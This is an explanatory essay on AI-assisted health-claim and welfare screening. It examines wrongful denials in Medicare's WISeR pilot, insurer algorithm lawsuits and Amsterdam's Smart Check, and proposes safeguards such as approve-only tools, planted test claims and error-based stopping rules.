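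If the software finds both, it can recommend approval. If it finds only the first, it might recommend refusal, ask for more records or give the request a score that determines who looks at it next. A clerk can deal with a duplicate bill or a missing signature, but deciding whether a treatment is medically necessary usually takes a clinician. The payer then approves or refuses the request, and the patient or provider (the doctor, clinic or hospital) can appeal.

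If this patient did have physiotherapy but the software reports no evidence of it, the software may have misread a scanned page, or the doctor's office may have forgotten to send the notes. A reviewer who opens the file can find a misread page in a minute or two, but one who sees only the software's summary can't tell which mistake occurred. If the notes were never sent, either reviewer would have to ask for them.

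### Who loses when a refusal is wrong

The loss depends largely on when the review takes place.

| Time of review | Effect of a wrongful denial | Who bears the loss first |
|---|---|---|
| Before treatment (prior authorization) | The patient waits, goes without treatment or pays for it | The patient |
| After treatment, before payment | The provider has done the work and receives nothing for it | The provider, unless it can bill the patient |
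| After payment | The payer takes the money back | The provider, or a patient whom the payer had reimbursed |

When review happens before treatment, the amount at stake can be more than most patients can afford. Williams (2026), in *The RFK Jr. Medicare AI Program Already Denying Seniors Care*, gives the example of a spinal cord stimulator, an implant that treats chronic pain. A patient with Medicare coverage pays a modest deductible and 20 percent of the cost, while the cash price without coverage is $30,000 to $50,000.

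When review happens after treatment, the patient doesn't have to wait for approval, but the provider risks not being paid for each case. In Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program's Lack of Details Worries Critics*, Greg Landsman, a Democratic congressman from Ohio, said he expected doctors to be "on the hook" for care the companies refused to cover. He thought some would go bankrupt and others would stop offering the treatment. When doctors stop offering a treatment, their patients lose that option and may never learn that a payment rule was the reason.

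Recovery after payment most resembles the two welfare scandals, because the payer demands money that the recipient may already have spent.

### How Medicare's WISeR pilot works

The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, a pilot of prior authorization in traditional Medicare, began on 1 January 2026 and runs until the end of 2031. Traditional Medicare had rarely required doctors to ask permission before treating someone, unlike Medicare Advantage, which private insurers run. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) calls the pilot one of the largest expansions of prior authorization in traditional Medicare's history.

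*His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) reports that the review covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, where about 6.4 million people have traditional Medicare. The rules apply based on where the patient is treated, so they can affect visitors too. The services reviewed include steroid injections for back pain, fusion of neck vertebrae, some nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. Axios' *Medicare's prior authorization has doctors on edge* (2025) also lists deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. Sources count either 13 services or 41, probably because some group related procedures together.

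The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, chose one technology company for each state from 66 applicants. A provider can ask the company for approval before treating a patient. If the company approves, the regional contractor that handles Medicare's bills will generally pay. If it refuses and the provider treats the patient anyway, the contractor will deny the claim, and the provider or patient can then appeal through Medicare's ordinary process. A provider can also treat the patient and send the bill without asking first. The company then examines the medical records before Medicare pays, according to a Senate record on congress.wiki (2026).

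CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* explains that if the company refuses the main procedure, Medicare also denies the claims for associated services, or takes back what it has paid for them. This makes sense if the refusal is correct, since Medicare should not fund the preparations for an operation it does not cover. But if the refusal is wrong, the loss includes payment for the associated services as well as the procedure.

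Virtix Health, the company reviewing requests in Washington, applies Medicare's existing national and local coverage rules. A clinician with relevant expertise must review each refusal, but approvals don't need clinician review. This should protect patients better than reviewing only a sample of decisions, but its value depends on how often the clinicians overrule the software, and that rate is not public.

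The pilot offers "gold-card" exemptions to providers with a strong record of approved requests, which may spare them most of the paperwork. The National Law Review advises providers in Washington to check whether they have an exemption. Exempting providers whose requests are nearly always valid should spare their patients delays. It also raises the proportion of invalid requests among those still reviewed, so a smaller share of refusals should be wrong if the tool performs as before.

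### What a contractor earns from a refusal

CMS pays the companies a share of the money their reviews save Medicare, up to 20 percent according to Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration*. It pays the regional contractors that normally review Medicare claims only what the reviews cost, so they gain nothing from a refusal.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that CMS calculates the companies' pay from requests that "did not result in a paid claim". In *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, Hanson notes two safeguards. A company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, and CMS pays less to companies that score poorly on quality. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained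 CMS's reporting guide through a lawsuit and found that low scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10 percent.

A rough calculation shows how much these safeguards might matter. Suppose a treatment costs Medicare $1,000 and the company receives 20 percent of that, or $200, for each request it correctly refuses. With 1,000 correct refusals, it earns $200,000. If it also refuses 200 valid requests and none of them leads to a paid claim later, it earns $240,000. A 10 percent quality reduction lowers that to $216,000, still more than the $200,000 it would earn by refusing only invalid requests.

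The company would end up worse off only if Medicare eventually paid for about 89 or more of the 200 valid treatments, either on appeal or after the doctor resubmitted the request with better evidence. That could happen, particularly where hospitals have staff to challenge refusals. CMS can also withhold payments, and the company might lose its contract. The pay formula therefore gives companies an incentive to refuse valid treatments, especially where patients and doctors give up easily, but it does not prove that any company has acted on it.

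### Delays and warning letters

CMS rejected requests to postpone the pilot and launched it about six months after announcing it. EFF sued CMS in March 2026, after the agency missed the deadlines for releasing records on the pilot, and published about 1,000 pages in September. CMS expects a decision within 72 hours, but the companies missed that limit for a significant number of requests, and one went unanswered for 83 days.

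About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company responsible for Ohio, told CMS that its software was incomplete and that it had not had time to test it fully with doctors. It planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Automatic approval produces no false positives, but in March, doctors in Ohio described patients in severe pain who had waited weeks for an answer. One doctor reported waiting more than six weeks for the tracking number required for a claim.

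The waits in Washington were also long. University of Washington Medicine told OPB for *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (2026) that approvals at its four hospitals were taking 15 to 20 days, up from one to three. Virtix had built its website for individual users, so colleagues could not follow up on a request if the employee handling it was ill. A survey of 16 hospitals published by the Office of Sen. Cantwell found that completing a procedure took four to eight weeks instead of two. Hospitals unhappy with the pilot had reason to report their worst experiences, but the problems they described match CMS's own complaints.

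Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, announced a second release of more than 800 pages on 27 October. It included letters that CMS had sent to four of the six companies between January and March. Hanson summarises them:

| Company and state | What CMS raised | The company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaited a decision letter, some for 23 days | It took full responsibility and had fixed most of the causes |
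| Zyter, Arizona | It had sent no decision letters to providers or patients | The faults were technical and did not affect clinical review |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and patterns of denials that raised questions | No written reply in the release |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Its website had missed an extended deadline | No written reply in the release |

Zyter's defence is only partly convincing. Its clinicians may have made sound decisions, and it joined the pilot about a month after the others. But without a letter, a doctor doesn't know whether to treat the patient, and the patient can't appeal a refusal they don't know about. Zyter told CMS that it was meeting the deadlines by the end of February.

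CMS later ordered Virtix to submit a plan for correcting its late decisions, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*. The article also describes a patient who needed more than two months to get an incorrect denial overturned.

Some of the burden does not appear in counts of refusals. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, a cattle farmer in Oklahoma who had for years driven two and a half hours each way to get an injection in his spine. When he arrived in February 2026, his clinic told him he now needed approval, and he had to return about a month later. Curry said the clinic then wanted a third visit just to fill in a form about how he felt. Because he got his injection, his case would not count as a wrongful denial, even though he spent ten hours on the road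 and about an extra month in pain.

### How many requests the companies refused

EFF reports that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the pilot's first three months. One of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. Terzo, also using the records from the lawsuit, reports 5,944 refusals by two companies over three months. The two totals cannot both be complete counts of the same decisions. They may come from different status reports or cover different things.

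Even a reliable count would not show how many refusals were wrong. Suppose a company refuses 550 of 1,000 requests, a denial rate of 55 percent. If exactly those 550 fail to meet Medicare's rules, it has made no mistakes. But the rate would be the same if only 400 requests failed to meet the rules and the company refused those along with 150 valid ones. It would then have wrongly refused a quarter of the 600 valid requests.

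A high denial rate is therefore a reason to check the files. CMS selected these services because it thought doctors overused them, so a company reviewing them might correctly refuse a larger share of requests than an insurer that screens all kinds of care. But some refusals may be due to incomplete paperwork from doctors new to the process. A patient can meet every medical requirement and still be refused because the clinic left out a page.

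In June 2026, 31 House Democrats asked CMS for figures that would help distinguish between these explanations: the number of appeals, the share that succeeded and the proportion of refused requests that Medicare eventually paid (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026). They also passed on complaints that doctors waited up to 90 minutes on the telephone to discuss a refusal with another clinician. At that point CMS had released no comprehensive data on the pilot, according to Becker's *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*.

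Neither CMS nor any of the six companies appears to have published a false-positive rate since. But CMS assesses the accuracy of the companies' decisions when it calculates their quality scores, and the members of Congress asked when it would share the findings of its first audit, so it probably has some evidence on errors. It would still need to separate the software's mistakes from the clinicians' to establish how much protection human review provides.

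### Fewer treatments in the pilot states

A study in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026 gave the first independent evidence of the pilot's effects. Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University compared the six states with the rest of the country, using electronic health records from the two years before the launch and the six months after. Steroid injections for back pain, the most common service in the pilot, were 15 percent less frequent than trends elsewhere predicted. Use of the other services fell by about 20 percent.

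The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* reports that the reduction in injections shrank from about 21 percent in the first quarter to 9 percent in the second, while the reduction in the other services shrank only from 21 to 18 percent. As a check, the researchers looked at services that CMS had planned to include but left out. Use of these services did not change significantly, which suggests that prior authorization caused the reductions.

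The result looks a little less dramatic in the raw numbers. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, notes that injections fell by 7 percent in the pilot states and rose by 14 percent elsewhere. Two-thirds of the gap therefore came from growth outside the pilot states. The researchers' estimate relies on the assumption that injections would otherwise have grown in both places, which the check on omitted services makes plausible but cannot prove.

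Levin-Scherz also says the records were not limited to Medicare patients, but the University of Minnesota says the study compared people in traditional Medicare. If the study included other patients, the pilot's effect on the people subject to it may have been larger than the study found.

A fall in use is an even worse measure of the error rate than a denial rate is. Suppose doctors in a state would normally give 1,000 patients an injection but now give it to 850. The company may have correctly refused 150 requests. Or the doctors may have decided the paperwork wasn't worth it and requested nothing for those 150 patients, many of whom qualified. The tool would then never have reviewed their claims, so it could not have wrongly flagged them. Some of the 150 may also be waiting for a decision and will get their injection next month.

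A company could also wrongly refuse a patient without changing use over six months, if the refusal comes in March and the patient gets the injection in May. Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) quotes Neprash as saying that the researchers cannot yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Barnett suspects that doctors are adapting quickly. If they are learning to send the right documents for the same patients, the pilot could add a lot of work while barely changing who gets treated.

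### Whether the pilot will continue

In May 2026 the GAO found that the document launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies, and that CMS should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. This finding concerns how CMS adopted the pilot, not whether individual refusals were correct. It let opponents force a vote, but in July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal the pilot.

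Opposition to WISeR comes from both parties. LeadingAge's *House Appropriations Committee Votes to End WISeR Model* reports that the Republican-led committee voted unanimously on 9 June to bar any spending on WISeR or a similar scheme in traditional Medicare. The bill stalled, and Congress passed a stopgap spending law that left the pilot running. That law expires on 11 December 2026, so the next spending bill could end the pilot within weeks. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and a group of House Democrats has recommended abolishing the pilot.

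CMS has considered expanding the pilot. A June 2025 planning document that EFF obtained lists air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans as possible additions. In some of these cases, a delay of several weeks could do far more harm than it does to a patient waiting for a back injection.

### A study with better numbers

Personify Health, which administers health plans for employers, used software from Health at Scale to screen bills before paying them. Personify's clinical reviewers examined the claims that the software flagged. Researchers from both companies, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Michigan published the results in *NEJM Catalyst*, a journal on healthcare delivery.

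Personify Health (2024) reported in its announcement of the study that it received more than 2.6 million claims from about 276,000 plan members between July 2022 and March 2023. It also reported that the reviewers reduced the payment on 54 percent of the flagged claims, saving $11.8 million, or 1.2 percent of total spending.

The software flagged about 3,010 claims. The announcement does not give this number, but we can estimate it by dividing the $11.8 million in savings by the average of $3,916 saved per flagged claim. By this estimate, reviewers reduced roughly 1,630 of the flagged claims and left about 1,380 unchanged.

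If we assume for now that every unchanged claim was valid, every reduced claim was invalid and the software missed no invalid claims, then 46 percent of the flags were wrong. Those 1,380 wrong flags would be only about 0.05 percent of the 2.6 million claims, and a company could truthfully advertise that figure without mentioning the 46 percent.

Even the 0.05 percent is misleading, because the software only looked for problems in claims above $4,000, so the other claims should not count. The announcement does not give the number of claims above the threshold, but total spending was $981.3 million, enough for at most about 245,000 claims of $4,000 each. If Personify measured the threshold and the spending in the same way, the false-positive rate was at least about 0.6 percent, more than ten times as high.

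| Valid claims counted | Wrong flags | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 2.6 million claims, minus those reduced | 1,380 | 0.05% |
| At most 245,000 claims above $4,000, minus those reduced | 1,380 | At least 0.6% |
| A hypothetical 50,000 claims above $4,000, minus those reduced | 1,380 | 2.9% |

The third row is closer to what one would expect if many of the large claims were well above the threshold. The flags and the reviewers' decisions are the same in all three rows, so a false-positive rate can't be interpreted without knowing which claims it covers.

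### Does a lower payment prove a mistake?

A reviewer who finds that a hospital billed the same scan twice has clearly found an error. Other reductions are harder to judge. The reviewer might decide that a patient needed only two of the three days in intensive care that the hospital billed, and another competent clinician might disagree. The hospital might also accept a smaller payment because disputing it would cost too much. The 54 percent includes any reductions of these kinds.

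The 46 percent is also uncertain. A reviewer may have left a payment unchanged because the claim was correct or because they missed the problem. Reviewers also knew that the software had flagged the claims, so they may have wrongly reduced payment on some valid bills. Without an independent check by people who cannot see the flags, the study cannot show whether the software identified the right claims or reviewers deferred to it.

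The reviewers left almost half of the flagged claims alone, so they were not simply agreeing with the software. This makes the system look better than one in which staff uphold nearly every flag, but the providers whose claims were left alone went through an extra check for nothing. Whether that is acceptable depends on how long the check took and whether the providers were paid in the meantime.

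Personify also presents the results as good for disadvantaged patients. Reductions for its most socially vulnerable members averaged $3,973 a claim, which it describes as 18 percent greater avoidance of inappropriate payments. If the bills were wrong, better checking protected these patients from unnecessary or careless treatment. But stricter review of clinics in poor areas could produce the same figures. Distinguishing the two explanations would require an independent review of claims from both the most vulnerable members and other members.

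### How few people appeal

Insurers often learn that a denial was wrong only if somebody challenges it. Medicare Advantage plans issued 4.1 million denials in 2024, according to a 24/7 Wall St. headline. Patients or their doctors appealed one in ten of these denials and won four in five of the appeals.

These proportions imply about 410,000 appeals, of which some 328,000 succeeded, or 80 percent of appeals and 8 percent of all refusals. The other 3.7 million refusals were not appealed. If half of them were wrong, the plans made more than two million wrongful denials, including those overturned on appeal. If one in twenty was wrong, the total would be about 510,000.

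People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 80 percent success rate may overstate how many refusals were wrong overall. But patients who are very ill or cannot find their records may give up even when they have a good case. A successful appeal can include documents that the first reviewer never received, so a refusal can be wrong for the patient even if the reviewer was not careless. An older report by the health department's inspector general, cited in the House Democrats' letter, found a similar success rate of 75 percent.

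WISeR patients have 120 days to file a first appeal, according to Williams. That is a reasonable time for preparing a case, but a patient in severe pain may need an answer within days. A doctor can treat the patient and appeal afterwards if the clinic can afford to lose the money.

### Lawsuits over insurers' algorithms

Patients are suing UnitedHealth and Cigna, two of the largest American insurers, over refusals they attribute to AI, as HEALTH CARE un-covered notes in *Democrats Move to Stop the WISeR Model*. The cases concern different tools and show two ways human review might fail.

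*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in federal court in Minnesota in 2023, concerns nH Predict, a model that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Patients' families allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates to end payment for nursing-home care against doctors' advice, and that employees had to follow the estimates closely. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions.

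The families also allege that the model has an error rate of 90 percent, because roughly that share of appealed refusals were later reversed. This inference is weak because the complaint also alleges that patients appealed only two of every thousand refusals, and those cases could differ greatly from the other 998. Such a low appeal rate is also worrying because an insurer could lose nearly every appeal and still keep almost all the savings from its refusals.

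In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but allowed two to continue. In those two, the families argue that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, which promised decisions by clinical staff and doctors. The judge did not decide whether the model was inaccurate or whether the company had used it as the families allege.

*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* concerns PxDx, a system that compares the diagnosis on a bill with the procedure. The plaintiffs rely on ProPublica's reporting that Cigna's doctors signed off refusals in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 refusals over two months. At that speed, one reviewer would need about six hours to get through all 17,900 flags in the earlier example of a million claims. Cigna says the system is simple sorting software, not AI, and that it speeds up payment for common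 procedures.

In March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of that case to go ahead, again without deciding whether particular refusals were wrong. Whether PxDx counts as AI may not matter much to the patients, because a doctor who approves a list without opening the files cannot catch a mistake made by any kind of software.

### The payers' case for screening

CMS defends WISeR partly by citing an estimate that a quarter of American health spending is waste. Even if the true share is much lower, there is still reason to review procedures, because Medicare spends public money and some procedures carry risks for patients who are unlikely to benefit. Levin-Scherz, a doctor who advises employers on health coverage, argues that prior authorization for elective procedures that lack clear evidence can save money and spare patients side effects. He also acknowledges that it causes a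 lot of friction and that denials have angered the public.

Checking a bill before paying it can also be kinder than demanding the money back later. If WISeR correctly refuses an operation in advance, the patient can consider alternatives and the hospital avoids an unpaid bill. Good software could speed this up by approving straightforward requests immediately, which would leave clinicians more time for difficult ones. The long waits in the pilot's first months are evidence that it was launched poorly, not that such a system can never work.

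Payers also argue that providers' own use of AI is driving up costs. Software can now draft a doctor's notes and suggest billing codes. Suppose a clinic charges $100 for a simple visit and $140 for a complex one, and codes 40 of every 100 visits as complex. If new software raises that to 50, the payer's cost per 100 visits rises 3.4 percent, from $11,600 to $12,000, although the patients receive the same care.

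Some of the extra cost may be justified, because busy doctors do not always record everything they do. But if the same software writes the notes and chooses the code, the notes are weak evidence that the code is right, so payers have good reason to look more closely. It is hard to tell how much of the growth in bills comes from better records and how much from exaggeration without comparing the notes with what happened in the visit.

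Screening software may not help much with that problem, because a tool that compares notes with coverage rules will tend to pass notes written to fit those rules. It may instead flag doctors who write their own notes and leave out a required phrase, even if they treat their patients more appropriately than clinics with better software do.

### How these systems compare with the two scandals

WISeR most resembles Robodebt in how it handles missing information. In both, the payer can treat a gap in the file as a reason not to pay, and someone else has to fill it. But a hospital with billing staff can do this far more easily than a benefit recipient looking for payslips from six years earlier. A small clinic may struggle, and a patient usually depends on the doctor to send the right records.

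The Dutch fraud team and Robodebt's managers were also under pressure to bring in money. WISeR goes further by giving private companies a share of the savings. Unlike the earlier schemes, it takes that money back when a patient wins an appeal, so the companies lose money on at least some mistakes.

Innovaccer's incomplete software and Zyter's missing letters recall Robodebt's rushed rollout. CMS reacted much sooner than the Australian department did. It warned companies within weeks of WISeR's launch and threatened to withhold Innovaccer's payments within three months, while Australia continued income averaging for almost three years after its defects became public. EFF's lawsuit and the *JAMA* study also made information about WISeR public within its first year, although outsiders know less about how its software works than they eventually learned about Robodebt's arithmetic.

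WISeR applies existing coverage rules, and a clinician must look at each refusal. The rules themselves have no known flaw comparable to income averaging. No published evidence shows that WISeR's companies treat ethnic groups differently, as the Dutch tax authority did, but nobody outside CMS has the data to test this.

Most WISeR refusals come before the treatment or the payment, so patients do not face demands to repay years of past benefits. A refusal can still harm a patient in ways that compensation cannot undo. In February 2026, Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman in Washington, asked for an injection to treat severe back pain. Medicare had previously covered it without much delay, according to Cantwell's office, but in March he received a refusal.

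## What would make AI-assisted review safe enough

No screening system can avoid every wrongful denial, so a payer has to decide in advance how many it will accept and how it would notice if there were more. AI-assisted review is safe enough if it meets four conditions that outsiders can check:

- after human review, few valid claims end in a wrongful denial
- no group of claimants has a much higher rate of wrongful denial than the others
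- each mistake does limited harm, and the payer can reverse it
- the payer discovers faults quickly

A low false-positive rate helps meet the first condition but does not guarantee that any of the conditions are met. The acceptable limits depend on what is at stake. One wrongful denial per 1,000 valid claims might be tolerable for duplicate bills but far too many for cancer treatment. The payer should set its limits before it sees any results, while nobody has a reason to defend the system.

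The last condition matters because wrongful refusals accumulate until the payer finds the fault. Suppose a payer handles 19,000 valid claims a week and a software update makes it wrongly refuse an extra 1 percent of them, or 190 a week. The fault would affect 760 claims if the payer found it in four weeks, and almost 9,900 if it took a year.

### Letting the tool approve but never refuse

A payer can let software approve clear cases and leave every possible refusal to a person. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for American health insurers. Insurers already approve most prior-authorization requests, so software could approve the simple ones immediately. A clinician would assess the more complex requests without an AI-generated summary or refusal recommendation, and insurers would have to attest that they work this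 way.

Amsterdam has used a similar tool since July 2025 for low-income residents who ask for relief from municipal taxes. According to *Discharge advice tool*, its entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, the software selects the requests that qualify and an official always makes the final decision.

This removes the wrong flag, but reviewers still know that the tool did not approve the files they receive. In the earlier example of a million claims, suppose the tool approves 900,000, including 2,000 invalid ones, and sends the other 100,000 to reviewers. If reviewers refuse 5 percent of the 92,000 valid claims among these, they wrongly deny 4,600, about half the 8,910 wrongful denials that resulted when reviewers upheld 90 percent of the wrong flags.

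But the reviewers now have more than five times as many files to read. If the extra work makes them treat a missing approval as a warning and they wrongly refuse 10 percent, the total rises to 9,200 and the advantage disappears. An approve-only tool is therefore safest when the payer uses the time it saves to review the remaining files.

### Having reviewers decide before they see the flag

Reviewers might judge a claim more independently if they had to record a decision before seeing the tool's advice. Mello and colleagues worry that software that gathers and summarises the evidence gives reviewers a preconceived idea of the right answer. To avoid this, reviewers would also have to start from the original records.

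A payer that wants to hide flags from reviewers has to mix in unflagged claims, because reviewers who receive only flagged claims know that each one has a flag. Adding one unflagged claim for every flagged one would double the work in the example, from 17,900 files to 35,800. Adding one for every four would increase it by only a quarter, but reviewers could still guess that most files were flagged.

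The evidence for having reviewers decide before they see the AI's advice is mixed. Doctors in Chanda's dermatology study answered first and still abandoned about a third of their correct answers when the assistant was wrong. But recording the first answer makes such changes visible. A payer could require a second reviewer, who has not seen the advice, whenever someone first finds a claim valid and then decides to refuse it. A similar rule in the dermatology study would have sent all 17 of those abandoned answers to a second doctor, along with many changes that were improvements.

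### Measuring deference with planted claims

A payer can measure deference by taking old claims that independent examiners have confirmed as valid, removing the claimants' details, adding a wrong flag to each and mixing them into the reviewers' ordinary work. The share of these flags that reviewers uphold is an estimate of the deference rate. The payer discards these decisions, so nobody loses money. Airport security services similarly insert images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans of real bags.

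The estimate is only as good as the number of planted claims.

| Planted claims | Wrong flags upheld | Measured deference rate | Plausible true rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0% | Up to about 6% |
| 50 | 5 | 10% | 3–22% |
| 50 | 15 | 30% | 18–45% |
| 300 | 0 | 0% | Up to about 1% |
| 300 | 90 | 30% | 25–36% |

Even if reviewers catch all 50, they might still uphold nearly 6 percent of wrong flags in the long run. But 50 planted claims are enough to reveal a serious problem, and testing that many takes little effort. Eighteen reviewers who each receive one a week would review 54 in three weeks.

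The payer also has to include subtle mistakes in the planted claims, because reviewers catch glaring errors more often and would look better than they are if tested only on obvious ones. Wrongful denials discovered on appeal are a useful source because reviewers missed them the first time. If a reviewer phones the clinic about a planted claim, someone has to be ready to answer. Staff may resent secret tests, so the payer should tell them that some claims are planted, but not which ones.

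### Random checks and a rule for stopping

Planted claims test only for mistakes the payer has thought of. Independent examiners can find others by checking a random sample of real decisions without seeing the tool's advice. But somebody then has to act on what they find, and Robodebt's managers could always dispute what the complaints meant.

A payer can prevent that dispute by setting an error level at which the system must stop. Suppose examiners check 200 refusals a month, and the payer suspends the tool if more than 20 of them are wrong. If the true share of wrong refusals is 5 percent, the payer will suspend the tool by mistake in only about one month in a thousand. If the true share is 15 percent, there is a 97 percent chance that the payer will suspend it after the first month's sample. A fault that affects only a small group could still go undetected, so the payer needs separate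 samples and limits for the groups most at risk.

At two hours a file, this would require two to three full-time examiners per tool. Mello and colleagues mention a large insurer with 1,000 AI tools and consider meaningful oversight of that many unrealistic. If even 50 of those tools recommended refusals, the insurer would need about 120 examiners, and it could reasonably decide to use fewer tools.

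When a payer stops the software to repair it, claims keep arriving. Claimants will have to wait unless the payer has planned a substitute, such as paying most claims and checking a random few.

### Limiting the harm of each mistake

A claimant can often spot an error faster than a reviewer can, but only after learning what the payer relied on. A denial that says only "not medically necessary" gives a patient nothing to check. If the letter says that the payer found no record of physiotherapy in the notes sent on 3 March, the clinic can supply the missing page. Software can easily draft specific reasons, but a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any decision, so the reviewer has to confirm that the drafted reason is the actual basis for the decision. Mello and colleagues report that fewer than a quarter of insurers tell providers when they have used AI.

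The payer should also carry the burden of proof when information is missing. Suppose 1,000 people do not answer a letter, and 100 of them owe $2,000 each. If the agency treats silence as proof, as Robodebt did, it also charges the 900 who owe nothing. If it closes every file, it gives up $200,000. Asking employers for records at $100 a file would cost $100,000 and let the agency recover up to $200,000 from the people who owe it. In reimbursement review, the provider holds most of the evidence, so a payer can fairly ask to see it before paying, but the payer should have to name the missing document and ask for it before refusing a claim.

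An agency should not collect a debt while the claimant is disputing it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended this pause and said people should have ample opportunity to challenge a proposed debt before the agency refers it for recovery. The cost is modest. If 10,000 people each dispute a debt of A$4,070 for six months, delaying collection of the A$40.7 million costs about A$800,000 at 4 percent annual interest, or roughly A$80 a person. When a payer refuses in advance to cover treatment, there is no debt to pause. The nearest equivalents are quick decisions in urgent cases and continued payment for care already under way.

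A successful appeal should also help everyone affected by the same error. The Royal Commission wanted the agencies to identify tribunal decisions that raised significant legal or policy issues and bring them to senior officials' attention. This would prevent those officials from claiming ignorance, but it would not oblige them to reopen other cases. Software can make reopening them easy. If a patient wins because the tool misread one hospital's forms, the payer can search for every refusal based on the same form. HMRC did something similar when it ran one payroll check across its open cases. But some appeals depend on facts specific to one person, so an examiner first has to establish what went wrong.

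### Paying contractors for correct decisions

WISeR's contractors earn a share of the money saved when they refuse claims. A flat fee for each decision would remove the reward for refusing valid claims, but also the reward for finding invalid ones, so the payer would have to check for both valid claims refused and invalid claims approved.

If a payer prefers to share savings, it can make wrongful denials unprofitable with a large enough fine. Let g be the contractor's gain from a wrongful denial that nobody discovers, and q the share that somebody does discover. Each discovered case then has to cost the contractor more than:

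g × (1 − q) / q

Better auditing reduces the fine needed to deter wrongful denials. If the contractor gains $200 from each one and only one in ten is discovered, the fine has to exceed $1,800, on top of returning the $200. If independent checks raise the discovery rate to half, a fine just above $200 is enough.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The case for most of these safeguards rests on past failures and arithmetic. Amsterdam ran a rare trial of a screening tool built with many precautions. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, which scored applications for welfare benefits and flagged some for investigation. Officials hoped it would lead to fewer investigations, find errors in a greater share of them and treat people more fairly than caseworkers did.

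Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Its designers chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets staff see how each characteristic contributes to the score. The city also sought advice from outside experts and the consulting firm Deloitte.

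Criticism from the Participation Council, a 15-member committee representing benefit recipients, persuaded the city to use fewer characteristics. But in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, arguing that an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications from 2021 and 2022. Investigators re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports, a journalism nonprofit, gives figures for the first model in its investigation *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. A false positive here is an application that the model flagged but that did not deserve investigation.

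| First model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False-positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants by every measure except the share of flags that were wrong, by which it looks harder on the Dutch. The measures can conflict because they are mathematically linked. With p for the base rate, s for the detection rate and w for the share of flags that are wrong, the false-positive rate is:

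f = p / (1 − p) × w / (1 − w) × s

In these data, about 47 percent of Dutch and 60 percent of non-Dutch applications deserved investigation. If a new model detected half of these in both groups, and 40 percent of its flags were wrong in both, it would still flag about 30 percent of the Dutch applications that did not deserve investigation and 49 percent of the non-Dutch ones. No adjustment can equalise all three rates while the share of applications deserving investigation differs between the groups, unless the model makes no mistakes or finds nothing. Those shares may be unreliable, because they depend on investigators' judgements.

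The city chose to equalise wrong flags as a share of all applicants, so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. That aim is defensible, but honest applicants in one group can still be flagged more often than those in another. Suppose a tool wrongly flags nine of every 100 applicants in each of two groups. If 90 percent of applications are valid in one group and 50 percent in the other, the false-positive rates (the share of valid applications that are flagged) are 10 and 18 percent.

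To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to applicants with a non-Western nationality whose applications had deserved investigation, and more to those whose applications had not. They did the reverse for applicants with a Western nationality. In tests, the gap between the groups almost disappeared.

The live pilot lasted about three months in 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another investigated it and a third made the final decision. Staff had training and written instructions to guard against automation bias.

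The model led to more investigations, and these were about as likely to find a problem as those that caseworkers started. It also showed new biases against Dutch nationals and against women, who were 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city set the threshold for flagging people too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 percent of people. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of flags, but a low threshold would not explain why the bias had reversed.

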